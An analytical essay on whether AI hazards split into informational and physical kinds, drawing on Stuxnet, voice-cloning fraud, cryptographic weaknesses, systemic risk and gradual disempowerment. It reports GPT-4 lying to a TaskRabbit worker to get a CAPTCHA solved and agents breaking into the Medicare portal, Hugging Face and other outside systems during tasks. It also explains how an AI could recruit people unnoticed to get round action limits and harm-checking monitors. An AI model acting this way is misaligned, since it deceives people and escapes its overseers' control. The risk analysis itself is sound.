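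AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. After AI tools helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, organisations hurried to install repairs. The US director of national intelligence said that some NSA systems then failed to restart. The outage came from a sensible repair to a real flaw, so it would be a stretch to call it an attack, an AI malfunction or an unrequested action.

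The flight stop was also a safety measure. When controllers can't rely on their communications, keeping aircraft on the ground causes delays but may prevent a disaster. A power grid can't be shut down safely in the same way, because hospitals can't wait four hours for electricity.

### What keeps the damage small?

Staff can often run equipment by hand. After the 2015 attack, Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours by going to substations and operating the switches themselves, and some American water utilities did something similar in July 2026. But in a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). A plant that once needed 20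 people on each shift may now employ five, some of whom may never have run it without computers.

Safety systems can help even when no one notices a problem, and they protect best when they are physically separate from the controls they check. In the tank example, a float switch that cut the pump's power at 4.8 metres would prevent the overflow, whatever command the controller had sent. The switch also has no program for a hacker to change. Many modern safety systems do have programs, and the FBI's account of disabled alarms and shutdowns shows that hackers look for them. In 2017 hackers reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the hackers had made a mistake.

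Local variety is another obstacle for attackers. Two water plants may use different pumps, controllers and chemicals, so a program that damages one may do nothing at the other. Experts quoted in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say that the specialist knowledge needed has long discouraged hackers, but that AI is lowering this barrier. The Monterrey intruder's lack of industrial knowledge supports their view. Variety also gives limited protection because plants buy their controllers from a few manufacturers. The family of controllers in the August warning runs equipment in energy, water, chemicals, food and several other sectors.

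### What makes it spread?

When many organizations rely on the same supplier, one mistake can disrupt them all at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. No attacker was involved, and the airlines and hospitals had little in common except the software.

AI could become a shared supplier of this kind. Suppose 100 water plants use separate control systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average one plant fails each year, and the chance that all 100 fail is practically zero. Now suppose they all use the same AI model, with a 1% chance each year of a flaw that makes every plant fail at once. The average is still one failure a year, but the failures would all happen together. Neighbouring plants couldn't help each other, and there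 would be too few engineers to visit them all.

Data centres are another shared dependency. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruption at data centres that run AI could set off failures in other critical systems. Even if a utility buys its AI and its backup from different companies, both may run in the same building.

Failures also spread because sectors depend on each other. NIST describes how the loss of a communications network could leave a power company unable to monitor its equipment. A large generator could then go offline, a substation could lose power, and the resulting imbalance could black out a wide area. Water treatment, sewage collection and fuel pipelines would then lose the electricity they need.

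This kind of dependence worsened blackouts in Texas during a winter storm in February 2021, with no AI or attacker involved. Power cuts stopped equipment that supplied natural gas, and the shortage of gas kept power stations offline. About 4.5 million homes lost electricity, many of them for days, and state health officials linked 246 deaths to the storm. The outage caused by the 2015 attack in Ukraine affected far fewer people and ended within hours. An AI-related failure would come closer to the scale of the Texas disaster if it hit a component that many utilities share and lasted longer than their staff could keep the equipment running by hand.

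## Which hazards belong to both kinds?

Some hazards need both an informational part and a physical part to do much harm. One objection to the two-channel division is that every physical-control hazard is fundamentally informational, because machines and their operators act on information about the world. Anyone who corrupts that information can cause physical damage without seizing a machine.

### Control depends on information

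A controller responds to readings rather than to the plant itself, so a stuck gauge can make a tank overflow. Control room operators are in much the same position because they mostly see the plant through screens. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field of cybernetics on this observation, and his book *Cybernetics* (1948) treats control and communication as one subject because steering anything requires messages about how it is responding.

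In 1979, a false belief led to severe damage at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. This light and a misleading water level convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, even though nobody had taken control from the operators and the pumps worked as they directed.

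Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, was designed to deceive operators while it attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The screens in the control room showed normal operation. The plant's own control program kept running, but it also received the recorded values, which did not trigger the software alarms.

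Stuxnet gave harmful commands to equipment, which makes it a physical-control hazard. It was also an informational hazard because it showed operators false readings that had been recorded earlier. The commands caused the damage, but someone would probably have noticed the trouble and stopped the process if the readings had been accurate.

The damage added by the deception is harder to estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that hit at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. But officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency said that up to 10% of these centrifuges broke in an ordinary year. The replayed readings also came from a version of Stuxnet that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges, whereas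 analysts usually blame the losses on a later version that changed their speed.

The objection is right that control always involves information. Giles quotes a Professor V. Lisovoy, who argued in 2010 that influencing how an opponent's data moves and is stored removes the need to destroy the opponent's facilities.

For a defender, though, it matters whether the data misleads a person or a machine. An engineer can fit a second gauge that works on a different principle and program the controller to stop the pump if the two disagree. An operator can become suspicious, phone a colleague or walk over and look at the tank. The objection therefore fails if "informational" means acting on people's minds, but the division has no good label for an attack that deceives the operator and the controller at once.

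### A cloned voice and a real authorisation

In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The insurer said thieves had used AI to imitate his voice. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were fake. The employee already had permission to make payments, so the thieves didn't need to compromise Arup's internal systems, and Arup said they had not.

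These frauds are informational hazards with a financial result. The same method could be used to interfere with a machine. Suppose an operator at a water plant gets a call in which a voice exactly like the shift manager's asks for an alarm to be switched off during maintenance. When the operator logs in with a real password and switches off the alarm, the informational hazard becomes a physical-control hazard too, because a false belief has led to a valid command.

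Intrusion-detection software may not flag this, since an authorised person used an authorised account. A better defence is a rule that staff must call back on a known number before acting on an unusual request. The plant could also require a second person's approval, or use an alarm that nobody can switch off remotely. Calling back protects the operator from being deceived, and the alarm protects the plant even if the operator believes the caller.

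### Instructions for a weapon

Suppose a chatbot explains to a user how to make a chemical weapon. On a literal reading, this is an informational hazard, because the chatbot has only produced text that changes what the user knows. But most people would call it a physical threat, and the MLCommons test and China's first AI safety framework both treat it as one.

A chatbot's advice on making a weapon is hard to classify partly because the chatbot doesn't need to persuade the user, who already wants the weapon. AI-written programs for attacking industrial controllers likewise give a willing attacker a better tool. It would be strange to put the programs under physical control and the advice under information just because a computer runs the programs and a person follows the advice.

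A narrower definition of the informational kind could cover only people whom an AI misleads or persuades. Advice to a determined attacker would then fall outside it, and would become a physical hazard when the user started to gather materials. But if the user is angry and undecided, and the chatbot supplies both the method and the encouragement, the conversation is persuasion as well as technical help. To classify it, the developer would have to know what the user intended before it began, which is rarely possible.

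The main defences are the same whether or not the user had already made up their mind. The developer can train the model to refuse, and suppliers of dangerous materials can check their customers. The usual defences against disinformation, such as fact-checking, are little help against weapons advice, which is most dangerous when it is correct.

### An AI that needs someone else's hands

An AI agent has no body, so it can act on the physical world only through people or through machines it can reach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists persuasion, deception and programming among the abilities that could make a very capable agent dangerous. Persuading someone who has a key to a building could be as useful to such an agent as getting a password to the building's computers.

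An early test showed a simple version of this. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The test shows that a short, plausible lie can be enough to get a person's help with a small task. It is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done alone, because the researchers gave it some help and carried out its actions in the browser.

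An agent looking for a helper has an easier job than a campaign trying to swing an election, because one helper may be enough. Suppose it contacts 5,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing. On average five would agree, and the chance that nobody would is less than 1%. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI could run many copies of itself in parallel, which would make that number of conversations practical.

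But people can also report a strange request. If one in 100 did so, the agent would get 50 reports as well as the five helpers, and a few reports might be enough for someone to shut it down. It could reduce this risk by making the request look ordinary. A courier who delivers a sealed package doesn't have to know what is in it, or that the customer is an AI.

The hazard becomes physical when the person acts. Until then, it consists of messages that may look harmless. This complicates two of the safeguards that Bengio and colleagues discuss. One is to limit the range of actions an AI can take. If an agent can't operate a valve but can message the person who does, the limit is weaker than it looks. The other is to have a separate, trustworthy AI estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. This is usually harder for a message than for a command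 to a valve, because the AI has to predict what the reader will do rather than what the water will do.

### A weakness in the mathematics

Cryptography protects both people and machines from impostors, for example through digital signatures. The sender signs a message with a private key, a number that nobody else has, and the recipient uses a matching public key to check who sent it. Web browsers use signatures to check that a bank's website really belongs to the bank. A controller at a water plant may use them to check that a software update came from the manufacturer.

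If someone could forge these signatures, a customer might trust a fake bank and a controller might install a fake update. The same mathematical weakness could allow both forgeries. A forgery is an informational hazard if a person relies on the signature and a physical-control hazard if a machine does.

This possibility became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error won't remove them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist attacks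 by quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that a discovery reported by its US partner was new, valid and relevant to cryptographic algorithms in current use, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Neither the centre nor the companies named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses would let an attacker forge signatures, read secret messages or do both.

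CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) describes how forgery could let an attacker pose as a trusted source and alter the commands and reports that pass between industrial devices. The attacker could then control equipment while sending false reports to whatever monitors it, much as Stuxnet did. CISA was writing about future quantum computers, so its analysis applies here only if the new weaknesses undermine the same protections. It also notes that industrial systems rely less on cryptography than office systems do, and that skilled attackers could cause similar damage without breaking any cryptography.

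The remedy for both kinds of hazard is to replace the weak algorithms, but this will probably take longer for machinery. Whitehouse said that people whose devices update automatically will get the new protection without doing anything. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, summarises a US National Security Agency warning that some devices have signature checks built in so deeply that they are hard to update. Their owners may have to buy new hardware. CISA expects industrial systems to be among the last to change.

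Protection against eavesdropping is also further along than protection against impostors. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already covers about 70% of British internet traffic. But Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of the security company Artemis, told gHale that none of the certificates his company sees among its customers are post-quantum. Certificates are signed files used to verify the identity of a website or device. Both figures can be right because a connection can use post-quantum encryption and still rely on an older method to check who is at the other end. But Hirshberg's customers may not be typical.

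### Physical attacks that are meant to frighten

A physical disruption can also be a way to influence people. In January 2024, hackers caused a water tank to overflow for less than an hour in Muleshoe, a small town in Texas. A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of the controls changing on screen, and far more people saw the video than were affected by the overflow. Two months earlier, hackers linked to Iran had taken over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and left an anti-Israeli message on its display. Staff switched to manual operation, and the drinking water remained safe. There is no sign that either group needed AI.

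These attacks began as physical-control threats and also became informational-psychological ones when the public heard about them. A group that wants publicity needs a real intrusion, so that officials can't dismiss the whole story as false, and something frightening to show, but it doesn't have to do much damage. An attacker could also combine the methods by spreading a rumour that the water is unsafe and then briefly cutting off the supply, which residents might take as confirmation.

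A disruption can have the same effect when nobody intends it. The cryptographic findings caused alarm before anyone was known to have used them in an attack. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Three US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new cryptography. The two messages could be consistent, since replacing equipment takes years, but worried investors didn't have the details to check.

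Almost any serious accident frightens people, so the informational label is useful only when the fear itself causes harm or when an attacker relies on it. In Muleshoe, taking the controls off the internet could have prevented both the overflow and the video. But once the video was public, the town also needed to quickly explain what had happened and say whether the water was safe.

### Can the division live with blurred edges?

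Someone who defends the two-channel division can accept all of these cases and still find the division useful. Doctors find it useful to distinguish injuries from infections, even though a dirty wound may be both and need cleaning as well as stitching. If most AI hazards are clearly of one kind, a few mixed cases shouldn't matter much.

Researchers could test whether most hazards clearly belong to one kind by having two people separately sort the 1,725 risks in the MIT repository by channel and compare answers. The defence would look strong if they agreed on 95% of the risks, but weak if they agreed on only 60%. Even at 95%, the remaining 5% might include the worst hazards, because an attacker who wants to cause serious damage has good reason to deceive the staff as well as the machines.

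"Blurred" is also a slightly misleading word for several of these cases. In the phone call to the water plant, a person forms a false belief, and then a machine receives a bad command. Both steps are clear, but the case is hard to classify because they have to share one label.

A defender of the division could label each hazard by where a defence could first act. For most of these hazards, the company that built the AI could act first, by training it to refuse or by limiting access to it, so this rule would put nearly everything in one group. It works better if we set the AI company aside and ask who could act next. The table applies this version to the six cases, including Stuxnet and Muleshoe, although neither depended on AI.

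| Case | Where it crosses the line | Next defence | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | False readings reach the operators' screens | Keeping the program out of the plant | Physical-control |
| Cloned voice at a water plant | The operator switches off the alarm | Calling the manager back | Informational-psychological |
| Weapons advice | The user gathers materials | Suppliers checking their customers | Physical-control, loosely |
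| AI that recruits a helper | The helper acts | The helper refusing or reporting the request | Informational-psychological |
| Forged digital signature | A person or machine accepts it | Replacing the algorithm | Both |
| Muleshoe | The public sees the video | Taking the controls off the internet | Physical-control |

The rule gives a usable answer in five cases out of six, and an organisation can use it to decide where to start. It classifies Stuxnet as a problem for plant security, which is sensible because keeping the program out would have prevented both the damage and the deception. Weapons advice fits the rule less well, because checking a customer doesn't protect a machine or correct a false belief.

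A forged signature has no single label because its remedy applies before the hazard splits into informational-psychological and physical-control threats. That is a reason to give the remedy to one team that covers both office and plant equipment. The team could still use the division to plan its work, starting early on the machinery that will take longest to replace.

The rule is weakest when the first defence fails. If the operator at the water plant believes the cloned voice and doesn't call back, the plant's safety depends on whether it has an alarm that the operator can't switch off. A company that treated the call purely as an informational hazard might have trained its staff well without installing the alarm.

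## Which hazards fit neither kind, and what do separate lists miss?

An AI agent that breaks into a database is as hard to place in the two-channel division as the wiped patient records in the earlier example, and so are job loss, discrimination and concentrated power. Separate lists of informational and physical hazards would leave all of these out. Even two complete lists could understate the danger, because a hazard on one can make a hazard on the other much worse.

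### Breaking in without persuading anyone

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), and accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The government revealed the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but objected that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Emails and text messages also show delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

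The agent didn't need to deceive the public, and a statistics portal doesn't control any equipment. Computer security classifies such failures by whether they compromise the confidentiality of data (only the right people can read it), its integrity (nobody alters it without permission) or its availability (it is there when people need it). The Medicare breach was a failure of confidentiality, and the wiped patient records would be a failure of availability.

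OpenAI had another case in July. Models under test, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform AI researchers use to share their work, when they were supposed to be completing a benchmark. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate responded by urging care in using agents.

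Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

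A break-in can do plenty of damage through stolen or inaccessible data alone, without leading to either of the two familiar kinds of hazard. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the example of WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers in Britain's National Health Service in 2017. That attack, which didn't involve AI, cost £92 million. A break-in can also be a step towards one of the two kinds. If the agent had altered the Medicare statistics, officials might have planned hospitals around false numbers, and if it had broken into a water plant, it might have reached the pumps.

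### Harm from AI that works as intended

Suppose a publisher replaces its 40 translators with an AI system that does the same work for less. The translators lose their income, although nobody has deceived them and no machine has gone wrong. The system's lower price changed the managers' decision, but that does not make it an informational-psychological hazard. A cheaper oven also changes what a baker buys, and if low prices counted as influence in the relevant sense, almost every useful product would be an informational-psychological hazard.

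Job loss may not last. Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, notes that AI could make workers more productive and create new kinds of work, as computers created a need for IT support. Even then, he expects there could be a difficult period while people learned new skills.

Dependence on AI is closer to the informational kind. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took on or assisted with 2,078 real job tasks. About 21% involved workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the AI, and in 97% of those, the agent was assisting a worker rather than replacing one. Most described people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. One could call this an informational hazard because excessive trust is a belief, but the agent may never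 have tried to persuade anyone or told the worker anything false. The harm starts when it makes a mistake that the worker can no longer spot.

The category that discrimination falls into can depend on whether a human makes the final decision. If a bank's AI wrongly rates people from one district as unreliable and a loan officer follows its advice, the AI has influenced a human decision. If the bank then replaces the officer with software that refuses the loans itself, the applicants suffer the same injustice, but there is no longer a person for the AI to mislead. This matters in practice because 74% of the discrimination scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues collected involve full automation.

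Surveillance moves information from the public to whoever runs the AI, the opposite direction from disinformation. According to Bales, AI can infer facts about people's mental health from their social media posts, and states can use surveillance to identify protesters. A protester can be imprisoned as a result without having believed anything false. Surveillance can also have a psychological effect. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites research on people who change their behaviour because they think someone may be watching, whether or not anyone is. That effect fits the informational-psychological kind, but imprisonment doesn't.

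Concentration of power describes who ends up in charge, not how they got there. A company might become dominant by selling a better product, a government by monitoring its opponents, and a general by using autonomous weapons in a coup. Only the coup clearly works by directing machines. The company might never break a law or mislead a customer, and it would become more powerful the better its AI worked.

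Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class power concentration and mass unemployment as systemic risks, a category alongside misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). They point out that systemic risks can arise even if no individual AI system behaves badly. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If translators lose their jobs to AI, for example, the publisher, the AI company and the readers who prefer cheaper books have all contributed.

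### Where does loss of control belong?

Loss of control is hard to classify for a different reason. It is a relation between people and an AI system that makes harm more likely but doesn't determine how the harm would happen. An AI that nobody can switch off might spread propaganda, open a dam or delete bank records, or it might keep doing its old job perfectly well.

A company that classified loss of control as a physical threat might guard its power supply and forget that the AI could send emails. Loss of control makes every channel more dangerous because people can no longer use the most obvious remedy, turning the system off.

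People could also lose control without any AI resisting them. Bales describes how companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions because those that refused would fall behind their competitors. Each could still switch its own system off, so a test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command would not detect this problem.

### How much do existing lists cover?

La Malfa and colleagues sorted scenarios, 222 recorded workplace incidents, and 11 failures from a study of AI agents into 15 categories of workplace risk. They then looked for each category in ten existing classifications, including the MIT repository and CSET's scheme.

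The older schemes covered harm to people well. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination, seven covered physical risks and six covered psychological and social risks. None fully covered operational or strategic failures; eight left out operational failures altogether, and seven left out strategic ones. Only two fully covered manipulation by an AI agent, because most of the others treated deception as something people do with AI or didn't mention it.

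These results partly reflect the study's method. The team built its categories from workplace risks and then compared them with schemes that mostly had other purposes, so it was bound to find gaps. The study's own scenarios, written by the language model GPT-4o mini, also left out geopolitics and security, and the team added that category only because of the recorded incidents.

A scheme can also cover almost every risk without separating them usefully. In another part of the study, 26 workers classified 130 risks using three taxonomies. They almost always found a category in MIT's list of domains, but 52% of the time they chose the same one, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A company that relied on those labels would learn little about what might go wrong with its AI.

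*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) takes a wider view. Its reviewers started with 1,781 documents, kept 86 and found 13 kinds of risk that could affect whole societies or economies:

- control
- democracy
- discrimination
- economy
- environment
- fundamental rights
- governance
- harms to non-humans
- information
- irreversible change
- power
- security
- warfare

Information and democracy mostly fit the informational kind, and security and warfare mostly fit the physical kind if we count cyberattacks as physical. The other nine don't clearly fit either. Environmental damage, for example, is physical, but a data centre can cause it by using a lot of electricity, without its AI directing any outside equipment. The reviewers didn't judge how plausible each risk is, so nine out of 13 indicates how much the division leaves out, but not how dangerous the omissions are.

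*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' concerns with an earlier version of the MIT repository and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports. To find those concerns, the team collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their AI models, from Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and nearly all of those sections were copies of others. After setting the copies aside, the team extracted 2,863 distinct risks. The table gives the share of each source that falls under five of MIT's domains.

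| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers mostly wrote about bias and technical failures, which also account for about half of the incidents. Both groups gave malicious use and misinformation a smaller share than these hazards had among the incidents. A list from any one source can therefore be misleading. For example, a company that asked only its engineers would hear a lot about biased outputs and very little about fraud.

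The figures for socioeconomic harm are harder to interpret. They may mean that researchers worry about it too much, but Rao and colleagues argue that slow harms take longer to appear and are less likely to reach the news. A decline in wages over ten years may have several causes and no obvious day on which to report it, unlike a deepfake scam, which has a victim and a date. So the 4% figure is weak evidence that socioeconomic harm is rare. The model cards are also from July 2024, before most of the recent incidents involving agents.

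### Harm that builds up slowly

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts sudden failures, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run grid, with slow erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media. The philosopher Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction for existential catastrophes, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under her decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI causes the catastrophe abruptly. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor.

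She illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

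A list of physical threats would include the blackout, and a list of informational threats would include the disinformation, but neither would show that the disinformation had made the blackout much harder to recover from. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of gap the "risk fragmentation problem". Her main criticism is that people who study social harms and people who study catastrophes work separately, but it applies equally to the two-channel division.

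*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that doesn't need a cyberattack. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would fall, and people would have less money to influence what companies produce. A government funded mostly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

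Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies might keep replacing people even if nobody wanted this outcome:

- A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to a faster competitor that doesn't.
- A trained AI system can be copied cheaply, but a human expert needs years of education.
- Employers have to obey minimum wage laws and pay social security contributions for people, but not for AI.
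- Students may stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, leaving employers with fewer people to hire.

Voters could try to protect human jobs by law, but companies with growing profits could lobby against them and pay for campaigns to change public opinion. This is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues think the process would be hard to stop. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford basic necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence that includes job displacement.

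Some steps toward disempowerment might involve propaganda or automated weapons, but the central one is that people become less necessary. Making power grids more secure or chatbots more accurate would not address this. Kulveit and colleagues also say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent disempowerment, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for doing so.

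Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts treat society as too passive because they include feedback that worsens the danger but ignore feedback that could slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects results to vary by place, since the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over companies.

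This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but a weaker reason to think that people would prevent it. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and warns that resistance could itself lead to serious conflict. He is also slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries within an overall trend towards greater fragility.

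### What happens when harms interact?

Bales calls his version a polycrisis, meaning several crises that make one another worse. His model consists of three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to make the total much greater than the sum of the parts, and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He aims only to show that each claim is plausible enough to investigate.

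He supports the claim about interaction by describing how harm from AI could weaken a society's ability to deal with other problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can use private hospitals might do little about a failing public one. Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what the problem is. A country weakened in these ways would struggle with almost any new threat, whichever list it was on.

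An invented example shows how much interaction between hazards can matter. Suppose a major power outage has a 2% chance of happening in any year and would cause 100 units of harm, while a disinformation campaign has a 10% chance and would cause 10 units. If they happen together, the total harm is 300 units, perhaps because false rumours send crowds to hospitals and keep repair crews from reaching damaged equipment.

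Two separate teams would each multiply the chance of their hazard by the loss it would cause. The outage team would get 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 units a year and the disinformation team 0.10 × 10 = 1.0, for a total expected loss of 3.0 units a year.

Now suppose 80% of outages coincide with a campaign, for example because the same attacker often plans both. The chance of both in a year is then 80% of 2%, or 1.6%. That leaves a 0.4% chance of an outage alone (2% minus 1.6%) and an 8.4% chance of a campaign alone (10% minus 1.6%).

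| What happens | Chance in a year | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage and campaign together | 1.6% | 300 | 4.80 |
| Outage alone | 0.4% | 100 | 0.40 |
| Campaign alone | 8.4% | 10 | 0.84 |
| Neither | 89.6% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 6.04 |

The true expected loss is 6.04, about twice what the teams calculated. Each team had the right figures for its own hazard, but neither was responsible for the years in which both hazards occurred.

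The result depends on how much extra loss the hazards cause together, as well as how often they coincide. If an outage and a campaign together caused a loss of only 110, the sum of their separate losses, the expected loss would be 3.0 however often they coincided. If they caused a loss of 300 together but coincided only by chance, the expected loss would be 3.38. The error becomes large only when the hazards tend to occur together and are much worse in combination.

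The separate lists would also mislead anyone deciding what to spend on prevention. Stopping every disinformation campaign would leave only the outages, cutting the expected annual loss from 6.04 units to 2.0, a saving of 4.04. The disinformation team would put the saving at 1.0, and a government that used that figure might reject a programme worth about four times as much as it thought.

Interactions can also reduce harm. A blackout might stop people from charging their phones, so fewer of them would see the disinformation. Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but he concentrates on scenarios that go badly. We can therefore use his model to find dangers that separate lists would miss, but not to determine whether interactions make AI more dangerous on balance.

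Fixing one problem can also make another worse. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) discusses AI systems that explain their recommendations to doctors. The explanations are meant to help doctors judge the advice, but a long one can overload a busy doctor, who may then accept the recommendation without checking it. Someone who measured only transparency would miss this problem and count the explanation as an improvement.

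### Can anyone test these accounts?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulating risks are too complex to track or predict. A theory that can treat almost any bad news as another step towards collapse may be impossible to refute, and it gives governments little guidance on what to do first. She replies that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would leave it out. She proposes monitoring how harms combine, looking for early signs of instability and using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis.

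This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore these risks because they are complicated, but it doesn't yet give us much reason to think that a collapse is likely. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much disruption a society could withstand, and a simulation would have to make assumptions about that. Bales is more modest, and compares his work to the way NASA considers how a space mission might fail. Engineers don't need proof that a part will break before they examine it, but they can usually test the part, and nobody can test a society by making it collapse.

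Researchers could still test some of the individual steps. To study interaction, they could compare outages of similar size and see whether power came back more slowly, or more people were hurt, where false rumours had spread. The accumulative hypothesis implies that societies under growing strain will take longer to recover from similar shocks. Steady or falling recovery times in countries with many AI-related disruptions would count against it.

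Economists can also check part of the gradual disempowerment argument. If AI makes human work less necessary, labour's share of national income should eventually fall well below 60%. A fall wouldn't show that people were losing political influence, which would need separate evidence. But if the share stayed roughly the same after AI had become able to do most jobs, the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be wrong.

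## Do coarse categories distort estimates of risk?

Coarse categories can distort estimates of risk in two ways. Putting very different hazards under one heading can make them look alike, and people tend to underestimate hazards that have no heading. Better numbers can help distinguish hazards that share a heading, but they don't help with hazards that were left out. Most of the evidence comes from older work on subjects such as fuel leaks, car repairs and the weather, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

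### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid whose rows are bands of probability and whose columns are bands of severity. An assessor places each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour is the rating. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Risk management*, green means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable.

Suppose two hazards each have a probability between 1% and 10%. One would kill between 100 and 1,000 people and the other between 1,000 and 10,000, so the second gets the higher rating. A closer study then produces exact figures.

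| | Lower-rated hazard | Higher-rated hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability band | 1–10% | 1–10% |
| Severity band | 100–1,000 deaths | 1,000–10,000 deaths |
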